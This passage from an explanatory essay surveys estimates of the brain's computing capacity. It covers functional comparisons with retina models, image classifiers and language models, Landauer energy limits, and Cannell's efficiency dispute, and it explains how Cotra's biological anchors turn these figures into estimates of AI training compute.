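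Carlsmith estimated the compute such networks would need to imitate a whole retina. The salamander network uses about 2e10 FLOP/s to predict a single cell, but nearly all of that goes into processing the image, which can be done once for many cells. If 2,500 cells share this processing, each needs about 1e7 FLOP/s, and a million cells need 1e13. If only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment share it, the retina needs about 2e15. Carlsmith used the lower figure but said he had no clear way to choose the number of cells. For the primate network, he assumed one copy per cell at 1e8 FLOP/s each, which gives 1e14 for the retina. Multiplying 1e13 and 1e14 by the same factors of 1e3 to 1e6 gives between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s for the brain.

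These networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as Moravec estimated for the same tissue. The functions he left out may explain some of the gap, but the tasks also differ. His programs extract useful information from an image, while the networks have to reproduce the timing of particular cells' spikes. Carlsmith points out that some image classifiers identify the objects in a picture using about the same FLOP/s as the salamander network, even though they take in about 60 times as many input values. The networks may therefore use far more compute than the retina's job requires. Similarly, later researchers imitated a single cortical neuron with a much smaller model than the earlier deep network.

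The retina networks, however, handle only small black-and-white images from a narrow set of scenes, and a full replacement would have to handle everything an eye sees. Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence that doing what the brain does takes more than 1e17 FLOP/s.

### The visual cortex and the wheelbarrow

Image classifiers allow a comparison with a larger part of the brain. EfficientNet-B2, a network designed to use little compute, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories using about 1e9 FLOP per image. Its top five guesses include the right label about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person's do. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that pace takes about 1e10 FLOP/s.

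Image-classifying networks have some similarity to the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes sight. Their early layers detect edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In a 2019 study of monkeys, Cadena and colleagues used a classifier's internal activity to predict V1 neurons' responses to natural images, and accounted for about half of the variation that a model could explain. But they had first excluded nearly half of the neurons they recorded, because the image explained so little of their activity. In mice, V1 also responds to the animal's movements and to its estimate of where it is in a maze. Classifying images is clearly a small part of what this tissue does, but the exact share is unknown.

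Carlsmith therefore had to guess what share of the brain's capacity goes into this kind of classification, and how much more compute a classifier would need to be as good as a person. It would need more because people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar scenes.

| Estimate | Share of the brain | Extra compute to match a person | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
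| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The tenfold allowance is there because the optic nerve carries more values than a typical classifier takes in. The hundredfold allowance is roughly what a larger network, BiT-L, needs to do better on photographs of objects in unusual settings. Carlsmith says he chose the thousandfold figure arbitrarily. The compute needed also depends on the task. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also locates each object in a picture, uses about 300 times as much compute per image as EfficientNet-B2.

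The share of the brain that a machine imitates may not be a well-defined number. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" That question has no correct answer, so even a lower bound as small as a millionth would be meaningless. He still takes the exercise as weak evidence that his range from counting spikes is not much too low, because an estimate well above 1e17 FLOP/s would require assuming that a classifier uses only about a thousandth of the compute needed to match even 1% of V1.

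### Speech, translation and a gaming computer

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied the method to commercial AI systems. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 transcribed spoken English and Mandarin about as accurately as people, using around 1e9 FLOP/s. Drexler assumed that the same task occupies more than 0.1% of a human brain, which puts the whole brain below 1e12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, and he compared it with 1% of the brain, which gives 1e13 FLOP/s. He concluded that a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s would exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. That figure is at least a hundred times both estimates, to allow for errors in the comparisons. The percentages are still guesses, because a person listening to a sentence also works out what the speaker wants and whether to believe it, and it is hard to say how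 much of the brain's activity is transcription alone.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued that AGI could run on an even smaller machine. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI at human speed. By AGI he meant a system that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allowed researchers about three years to improve the software after they learned how to build such a system. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, for a system meeting a much easier standard, was 3e17 FLOP/s, several thousand times what the card can do.

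Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of spikes. He preferred the lower synapse count and firing rate, which give 1e13 to 1e14 spikes arriving at synapses per second, and allowed one FLOP for each. He then argued, without deriving the figure, that a programmer who understood the brain's methods could run them directly instead of imitating neurons, which would reduce the compute by perhaps another factor of 100. He therefore regarded 1e14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. The card can perform 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

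The card also needs enough memory, which Byrnes estimated with his own functional comparison. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. He also guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would fit into 100 gigabytes and holds about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. By these guesses, a tenth of the cortex would need about one gigabyte and the whole cortex about ten. The card can read ten gigabytes from its memory 100 times a second.

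One commenter objected that this nearly assumes its conclusion. If a language model from 2022 already stores everything needed for human-level language, a small memory is obviously enough, but the hardest part of the question is how much capacity human-level ability requires. A system may need spare capacity to learn, even if someone could later compress what it has learned. Byrnes largely accepted the distinction between stored knowledge and capacity when he revised the post in 2024. He also raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. The new limit exceeds the card's own memory, but Byrnes kept his estimate at 75%, saying he had already left room for such errors.

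Another commenter argued that memory bandwidth, the rate at which the card can fetch stored numbers, would limit it long before arithmetic speed did. A brain stores each synaptic weight at the synapse that uses it, while a graphics card fetches weights from separate memory. Fetching one byte for each of 1e14 operations a second would take about 100 such cards. Byrnes replied that software need not copy the brain's layout, and that most of what a person knows is not in use at any moment. Nobody can test either claim without the software. But even if the commenter is right, the requirement grows only from one gaming computer to a small cluster.

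### Measuring communication

Since moving data is often harder than arithmetic, some researchers have compared brains and computers by how much they communicate. One measure is traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A standard benchmark times a computer as it searches a large random network by following every link, and each link followed is one traversed edge. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, from a research project on the future of AI, treats a spike crossing a synapse as the equivalent event in a brain:

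1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8e13 to 6.4e14 TEPS

The best computer on the benchmark in 2014 reached 2.3e13 links a second, which is within this range. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts the brain estimate to FLOP/s using a sample of eight supercomputers, which typically followed about 1.9 billion links a second for every 1e12 FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, they perform the equivalent of about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

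This agrees with the upper part of Carlsmith's range, but the agreement is weak evidence. The TEPS figure is the same count of spikes at synapses that he used, and the conversion in effect assigns about 500 FLOP to each one. That ratio comes from how engineers balance computation and communication in supercomputers, and AI Impacts had not investigated whether it applies to brains. The TEPS figure is more useful without the conversion, as a separate requirement for any machine that copies the brain's pattern of connections.

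### What language models add

Language models can do a much wider range of tasks than a speech recogniser or an image classifier, so they should make a better comparison. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it performs roughly two FLOP per parameter it uses, one multiplication and one addition. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 3.5e11 FLOP per token. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people speak, that is 3.5e12 FLOP/s.

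Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the companies behind the leading models of 2025 and 2026 rarely say how many. If we assume wide ranges of 1e10 to 1e12 parameters per token and 10 to 100 tokens per second, a model needs 2e10 to 2e12 FLOP per token, or 2e11 to 2e14 FLOP/s, and somewhat more for long documents. Unless these assumptions are badly wrong, one copy of a model that writes professional-quality software runs on less than the 1e15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough for a whole brain.

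"Human speed" is hard to define for such a system. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning to answer a question that would take a person ten minutes, it matches human speed at about 17 tokens a second. If it has to try twenty approaches to find one that works, it needs twenty times as much compute to match that speed.

Scaling up to the whole brain is harder still. Byrnes tried it with GPT-3. He assumed that the model does roughly what a tenth of the cortex does, and that one pass through it, including the calculations for learning, corresponds to a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. He estimated that the model used about 3e11 FLOP per thought and the cortex about 3e12. A commenter put the model's figure at 8e11, which is about equal to the cortex's given how rough the numbers are. But GPT-3's abilities did not match any tenth of a person's. Byrnes guessed that it knew a hundred times as many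 facts as anyone alive, yet it was much worse than people at working out how to do something new.

Such uneven abilities can bias the estimate in either direction. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, remarked in 2018 that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. Scaling up from chess would suggest that human intelligence needs almost no compute. Multiplying two long numbers mentally occupies a large part of the brain, while a computer does it in a single FLOP. The functional method works only for tasks that machines can already do, and the tasks that suit machines tend to be automated first, so its estimates are probably biased low. But an estimate can also be too high, because a model that uses much of its capacity for knowledge no single person has may use more compute than a person's abilities require.

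If a system could do the full range of human cognitive work, researchers would not need to guess what share of the brain it imitates. The FLOP/s it used at human speed would, by definition, be enough for AGI.

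## What the brain's energy use says about its computing

The estimates based on spikes and on imitating brain regions would be too low if the brain did much of its computing in some way that nobody has noticed. An upper limit based on energy might cover that computing too, because any process that erases information must release heat, and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. Carlsmith calls this approach the limit method.

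Some physical limits on computing are too loose to help estimate what the brain does. In 2000 Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5e50 operations per second, but the memory of a laptop running that fast would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. The energy needed to erase information sets a much tighter limit for anything that works at body temperature.

### Why erasing information produces heat

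Entropy measures how many different arrangements a system's parts could be in. It equals Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of that number. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so the heat released must be at least:

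Q = kT ln 2

This is Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961. It applies to anything that erases information, so researchers can also use it to set an upper limit on how much computing took place on the whole Earth during evolution.

The physicist Jess Riedel, whose views appear in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), thinks the principle follows almost directly from the definition of temperature. A brain could store some entropy in its own parts for a while, but eventually it has to pass the entropy to the blood and skull. Their temperature, about 310 kelvin, is therefore the one to use, however cold the air outside may be. The calculation is:

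1.38e-23 joules per kelvin × 310 kelvin × 0.693 = 3e-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3e-21 joules = 7e21 bit erasures per second

*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gets the higher figure of about 2e22 by dividing the same 20 watts by 1.3e-21 joules. The formula gives 1.3e-21 at body temperature with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which may explain the difference. The two limits differ by little more than a factor of two.

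By loose estimates, the brain uses about 40% of its 20 watts for upkeep, such as making proteins, and some of the rest only carries signals from place to place. Subtracting this non-computing energy would probably lower the limit by less than a factor of ten, so Carlsmith leaves it in.

### From bit erasures to FLOP

A FLOP on an ordinary computer erases many bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit number erases at least 8 bits, because 16 go in and 8 come out, unless the computer saves one of the inputs. Real chips erase far more in intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites a 2011 study by Hänninen and colleagues in which the most efficient digital design examined needs 8n² erasures to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 for 8-bit numbers.

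Another conversion uses ATP, the molecule that supplies most of the energy for work inside cells. Breaking down one molecule releases about 25 kT, and the brain can use at most 1e20 to 2e20 molecules per second.

| Minimum cost of each operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 bit erased | 7e21 |
| 8 bits erased, the least for an 8-bit operation that saves no input | about 1e21 |
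| 1 molecule of ATP | about 1e20 |
| 512 bits erased, as in an efficient digital multiplier | about 1e19 |

If the brain performed FLOP as a chip does, the rows based on erased bits would give an upper limit on how many it could perform. But the brain may work quite differently, in which case a limit on its erasures does not directly limit the FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same tasks.

Carlsmith explains the problem by extending his comparison with a bridge. Mortar stands for bit erasures, bricks for FLOP, and steel for whatever operations the brain uses. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar. Then 100,000 bricks are enough to build another bridge if the old one is made of bricks. They may not be enough if it is made of steel, because a steel beam might replace many bricks while needing hardly any mortar.

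The brain might, for instance, compute without erasing much. An operation is logically reversible if its inputs can always be worked out from its result. Ordinary addition isn't, since 8 could have come from 3 + 5 or 2 + 6, but keeping the 3 alongside the 8 makes it reversible. Saved numbers would soon fill the memory, so a reversible computer copies out its answer and then runs its steps backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Riedel says that a large computation made reversible by a method Charles Bennett published in 1989 is at worst about two or three times slower.

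In theory, then, a computer could do an enormous amount of arithmetic with very few erasures. For example, factorising the product of two primes loses no information, because the product and the primes determine each other, but it takes a great many FLOP when the product is large.

The brain might also compute with physical processes that use little energy but take many FLOP to imitate. In 1998 Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit, but only 4 to 8 in an analog circuit that represents the numbers as electric currents. If neurons compute in similar ways, a single erasure in the brain might correspond to several FLOP.

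### Why most of the experts accepted the limit

The conclusion that 7e21 FLOP/s is enough assumes that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP can reproduce what matters about that step. Riedel thought it very unlikely that a computer would need more than one FLOP per erasure. Useful computing usually discards information. For example, when a rock flies at someone's head, trillions of photons bounce off it into the eyes, and the brain must reduce this to a choice between dodging left and dodging right. Riedel's conclusion also depends on a digital computer being able to simulate the brain's kind of computing without much extra work. He gave a small probability to this being false, and said he would be fairly shocked if it were.

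Jared Kaplan, a physicist then at Johns Hopkins University, took a similar view in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020). He expected most computing systems to erase roughly one bit per operation, because they rarely do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. He thought the brain's computing was many orders of magnitude below the limit. He suggested that using the limit to estimate the brain's computing was like using the world's population to set an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election.

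Kaplan still found the limit useful as an argument against the view that matching the brain might take a very detailed biophysical simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating the brain's metabolic chemistry, 1e25 FLOP/s, is more than a thousand times the limit. If the argument is sound, a machine could do everything the brain does without simulating it in that much detail. The argument does not rule out Carlsmith's figure of about 1e21 FLOP/s for modelling every neuron with the deep network that was fitted to a single neuron.

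These reasons rely partly on how people write software, and evolution may have worked differently. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he does not see erasing bits as the natural default. He suggested that if evolution had access to useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

Carlsmith finds the evidence from the brain's hardware more persuasive. Avoiding erasures saves energy only if the parts doing the computing waste almost none themselves, and engineers are far from building such parts. A V100 chip uses about a billion times as much energy per FLOP as kT ln 2, the minimum needed to erase one bit, so a reversible version would have to be about a billion times more efficient to use less than that minimum.

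The brain's known parts are wasteful by this standard too. A typical spike in the cortex releases 1e10 to 1e11 kT as heat. A spike can affect many synapses, but dividing its energy among 10,000 of them still gives each one at least a million kT. If each spike arriving at a synapse counts as 100 FLOP, the top of Carlsmith's range, that is at least 10,000 kT per FLOP.

Kaplan gave physical reasons for expecting such waste throughout the brain. Cells make their signals large enough to stand out from random noise, and the extra energy ends up as heat. Many signals also travel by diffusion, which increases entropy. To compute reversibly, each neuron would need a specialised component in a carefully controlled environment, and that component would be hard to keep working for long. Kaplan also doubted that neurons do much hidden computing of any kind, because neurons are fairly similar across species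 and he found it implausible that those of very simple animals compute a great deal internally.

Some biological processes run much closer to the Landauer limit. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Kempes and colleagues, who found that cells building proteins use only about ten times the Landauer minimum energy per amino acid. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, told Carlsmith that nearly reversible processes might play some part in the brain's computing, but he saw no evidence that anything in biology resembles what engineers in his field are trying to do. The high energy use of spikes doesn't rule out low-energy computing inside the cell, but nobody has identified a process there that would need anything like 1e21 FLOP/s to imitate.

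An argument based on how much energy the brain's parts waste depends little on Landauer's principle. The brain's known parts use far more energy than kT ln 2, so there is no special reason to assume that the brain uses only that much on each useful step. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2e19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers it very unlikely that a machine would need more than 7e21 FLOP/s, but he does not regard this as a hard physical limit. His confidence comes partly from the lower results of his other methods, so it is not a fully independent check on them.

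### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limits

Jacob Cannell, who has written about brain efficiency on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency that a conventional, irreversible computer of its size could reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had put the gap at a factor of about a million, according to a passage by Cannell quoted in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

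Cannell's main objection to the usual calculation is that kT ln 2 is far too little energy for practical computing. He says that figure applies only to operations that are extremely slow or no more reliable than a coin toss. Heat can randomly push a bit over an energy barrier of height E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), so a reliable bit needs a high barrier. Cannell allows up to 1 electronvolt, or 1.6e-19 joules, which is about 50 times kT ln 2.

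He then adds the cost of moving information, charging about 1e-19 joules for every nanometre that a bit travels. He estimates that the brain has about 1e18 nanometres of wiring, counting dendrites as well as outgoing fibres. If the wiring carries an average of 10 bits per second, the cost is:

1e18 nanometres × 10 bits per second × 1e-19 joules = 1 watt

Cannell treats each synapse as an analog multiplier that represents a number by how many charged particles cross a membrane. Random variation in that count limits precision, and each extra bit takes four times as many particles. By his formula, 8-bit precision takes 2^16 particles, or about 65,000. At roughly 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 1e-15 joules, so the 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second that he attributes to the brain's synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

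If Cannell is right, the energy limit on the brain's computing is far lower than Carlsmith's. At 1e-15 joules per operation, the brain's whole 20 watts would power only 2e16 operations per second, even with nothing left for wiring or upkeep. Cannell concludes that physics rules out rates much above 1e15, more than six orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's 7e21. That limit would exclude most of the upper half of the range Carlsmith gets from counting spikes. In Cannell's account, the brain is near its limit because each operation uses a lot of energy, so its high efficiency is no reason to expect a high operation count.

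Critics have challenged each part of the calculation. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes the factor of 50 for reliability. In principle, a device can protect a bit with a high energy barrier without turning all of that energy into heat when it erases the bit. Cannell replied that he was describing the kind of computer people know how to build, and cited Landauer and several later researchers in support.

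Critics of Cannell's wiring model objected that Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, and that a signal moving along a wire does not erase a bit at every nanometre. Cannell answered that his model correctly predicts the energy used by real chip wiring and coaxial cables. This is some evidence that the model describes existing wires, but it does not show that wires using less energy are impossible.

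The dispute over synapses matters most for the count. Yudkowsky asked how a synapse could be near any limit when sending one spike involves thousands of molecules and ions, all moving irreversibly. Cannell answers that an accurate analog multiplication needs that many particles. But on the simplest account of a synapse, an arriving spike requires only an addition, and in most of the estimates Carlsmith collected, a synapse stores a few bits. By Cannell's formula, 4-bit precision would take 256 particles, compared with 65,000 for 8-bit precision. He accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

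*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* also objects that Cannell compares amounts of computation in brains and chips, while Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do its tasks. Even if every synapse performs an efficient 8-bit multiplication, the tasks may not require that many multiplications. Cannell's argument could therefore show that higher estimates are implausible, but not that a machine needs 1e15 operations per second.

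### Carlsmith's judgement across the four methods

Carlsmith's fourth method compares how brains and computers move information. Besides the figures for links followed per second, he reports Christiano's comparison of the brain with a V100 chip. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. The chip moves about 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3e11 to other devices. If the brain compares no better with the chip in computing than in communication, it needs no more than the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. However, storing one byte for each synapse would take between 3,000 and 30,000 of these chips. Carlsmith had not checked the communication figures and gave them little weight.

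He relied most on counting spikes, with weak support from image classifiers, and the energy arguments made very high figures seem unlikely to him. He therefore judged that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with under a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required.

His more detailed probabilities concern a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain:

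| FLOP/s needed to run the model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | about 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | about 30% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | about 30% |
| 1e17 to 1e21 | about 20% |
| Above 1e21 | about 5% |

These figures give a 45% chance that such a model could run on less than 1e15 FLOP/s. Overall, he judges the chance to be slightly higher, because a machine that only has to do the brain's tasks need not copy its neurons and synapses, and might need less compute.

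He puts 5% of his probability above 1e21 in case the experts and arguments he found convincing are wrong in some basic way. The brain might, for example, depend on chemical or continuous processes that use little energy but take a very large number of FLOP to reproduce.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, but they were not a representative sample. They were people willing to discuss the question, and some were recommended by earlier interviewees. He thought this selection plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. Many of the experts also said that opinions on how much detail a model needs, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, their training, or wanting their own research to be important.

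Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, and he found no consensus in neuroscience or any other field. His probabilities were still changing in the last stages of the project.

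## From running a brain to training one

Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for doing an adult brain's work doesn't include the computation needed to produce the software. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that the ratio of training to a year of running might be several hundred million. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a year of running takes about 3e22 FLOP. Training would then take about 6e23 FLOP at a ratio of 20 and about 1e31 at a ratio of 300 million.

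*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Some of its estimates are close to both figures, and others are far above them.

### One childhood's worth of computation

The lifetime anchor starts from the compute a brain performs by the time a person reaches peak productivity. Cotra assumed this takes an intelligent person a billion seconds, in which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 1e24 FLOP. That is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra thought a machine would need more, and raised the median a thousandfold to 1e27 FLOP.

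One reason was that machines had needed far more experience than people. By her count, GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 100 human lifetimes of experience, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 on 200, and AlphaStar on 10,000, yet none of these systems was transformative. She also cited a brief comparison by Paul Christiano, which found that human technologies tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. Training is more like manufacturing. Babies may also start with an intuitive sense of faces, objects or the structure of language, which would reduce what they have to learn. And a model that needs more FLOP/s than a brain will usually have more parameters and need more data, which raises the training total further.

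Cotra says she chose the size of the shift "somewhat arbitrarily". Her evidence could support a shift of two orders of magnitude, based on the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on, or five, based on the worst manufacturing costs. She then adjusted for the fact that no company had already built such a system, which moved the median to about 1e28.

Later measurements of how much experience machines need vary just as widely. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) extrapolated the learning curves of game-playing networks to networks of unlimited size. They crudely estimated that such a network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much practice as a person to play Dota 2 equally well. For StarPilot, a simpler game, the factor was about 10,000. The comparison is biased against the networks because they had to learn to see while they learned to play,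 whereas people already could.

A model can need more experience than a child and still use less computation. GPT-3's training took about 3e23 FLOP, less than the lifetime anchor, because GPT-3 performs far fewer FLOP than a brain for each second of reading. The extra experience adds a very large amount of computation only when the model is also close to the brain in size. Cotra thought the lifetime anchor could be right if a transformative model ran on as little as 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s, or if researchers found a way for a large model to learn from vastly less data, but she considered both unlikely.

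### A network the size of a brain

For her neural network anchors, Cotra took the speed of the model from biology and most of the rest from machine learning:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value in her report |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 1e16 |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per data point | 1 to 1e9 |
| P | Number of parameters | 3e14 |
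| K and α | Constants that relate the amount of data to the number of parameters | 1,700 and 0.8 |

K·P^α is the number of data points, and each one takes H subjective seconds of experience. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person processes in one second, which for a language model means reading three or four words. F is ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than brains.

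To estimate P, Cotra assumed that a network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Matching the pace of human speech, reading and reactions would take 0.1 to 10 such passes a second. A model running at 1e16 FLOP/s would then have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3e14, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 3e13 data points, the formula gives her median for short horizons:

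1e16 × 32 × 3e13 = about 1e31 FLOP

Changing only the horizon, to one year or about 3e7 seconds, gives:

1e16 × 3e7 × 3e13 = about 1e37 FLOP

The figure of 3e13 data points comes from working backwards from Cotra's median. Putting the values in the table into K·P^α gives about 6e14 data points and a short-horizon total of 2e32 FLOP. Cotra combined wide probability distributions instead of multiplying typical values, which may explain the difference.

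| Neural network anchor | Range of horizons | Middle of the range | Cotra's median, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 |

Between the short and long anchors, the middle horizon grows about a millionfold and the median compute about ten-millionfold, so horizon length accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude. The remaining factor of ten matters little when the distributions are so wide. Epoch AI's guide centres the same two anchors on 1e32 and 1e37, a gap of five orders of magnitude.

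### How long a learner waits for feedback

Horizon length is how long it takes to learn whether a prediction or decision was good. A program predicting the next word gets this feedback immediately, while someone running a company may wait years for it. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible.

Cotra's case for long horizons starts from the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent is much less efficient, and she doubted that researchers could soon design a better method by hand. They might instead use gradient descent to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. To find out which of two models learns a skill faster, researchers have to let both learn it, which could take months of experience.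 Natural selection probably improved animals' ability to learn over generations lasting months or years, so Cotra started by assuming a horizon of similar length.

She illustrated the cost with a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and that the model runs at 1e11 FLOP/s, about a tenth of her figure for a mouse's brain. For about 3e9 parameters, the formula gives 2e25 FLOP, which she priced at $200 million in 2020, so she was not surprised that nobody had built such a model.

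Several methods might shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for steps they expect to help later, much as adults praise a child for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain them together to make a long decision.

Some long-term lessons may also be simple enough to need few examples. Cotra imagines a program that controls a complicated body and earns a reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. The program gets quick feedback while it learns to move, which is the hard part. Only the simple lesson of continuing left has to be learned from the delayed reward. OpenAI's Dota 2 program may be a real example. It played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, in a game that lasts much longer, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

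Most tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose that 80% of the training data has a horizon of one second, 80% of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is then about 15 minutes. If the share is 20% at each stage, the average is 4.4 years. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% multiplies the compute by more than 100,000, and nobody knows the right share.

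Hilton and colleagues tested whether the data a learner needs grows in proportion to the horizon. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and varied how many later rewards the algorithm took into account when judging each answer, from about 1 to 256. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Doubling an already long horizon therefore nearly doubles the data needed, but lengthening a short one may increase it much less than Cotra's formula implies. The digits came in random order, so the learner didn't have to explore to find out what works, as it would in many long tasks.

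A theoretical result also supports part of Cotra's formula, in which a longer horizon increases the compute needed for each data point but not the number of data points. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) proves that the number of complete attempts a learner needs can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the horizon. The proof covers only problems simple enough to list every situation in a table.

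In practice, it is hard to determine the right horizon for a real task. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concludes that measurements are too unreliable for forecasting. Developers can also do most of the training on short-horizon tasks and only a little on long ones, as when they train a language model to predict the next word and then refine it using human ratings. The paper therefore leans towards shorter horizons. Cotra's long-horizon median assumes that no such shortcut works, so it is better read as an estimate of the compute needed without one.

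### Why the brain's speed counts almost twice

A higher figure for the brain's FLOP/s raises the neural network estimates in two ways. If the figure were ten times higher, F would rise tenfold. Cotra also ties the number of parameters, P, to F, so P would rise tenfold as well, and the number of data points would grow by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Total training compute would therefore be about 63 times higher, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. If data grew in direct proportion to parameters, the increase would be two orders of magnitude.

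Carlsmith's range from counting spikes, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, covers four orders of magnitude. In the neural network anchors it grows to about seven, as large as the gap between the short and long horizons, because a higher estimate of the brain's speed also raises the estimate of the training data needed. In the lifetime anchor it stays at four, because the length of a childhood does not depend on how fast the brain computes. Epoch AI has criticised Cotra's model for having so many free variables that its range of results is very broad, and the link between speed and data widens that range further.

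### How much data a larger model needs

Cotra's value for α came from limited evidence about how training data should grow with model size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who studied language models, provided the leading guidance in 2020. They recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, which makes α equal to 1. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of the adjustments changes during training. That schedule didn't suit short runs and made training on less data look worse than it was. To check their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model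 with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times as large and had used the same compute on about a fifth as much data.

nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* posted the result on the AI Alignment Forum, where Jacob Hilton applied it to Cotra's estimate. Hilton calculated that if a transformative model had to be 100,000 times larger than current ones, it would need about ten times as much compute as α = 0.8 implies.

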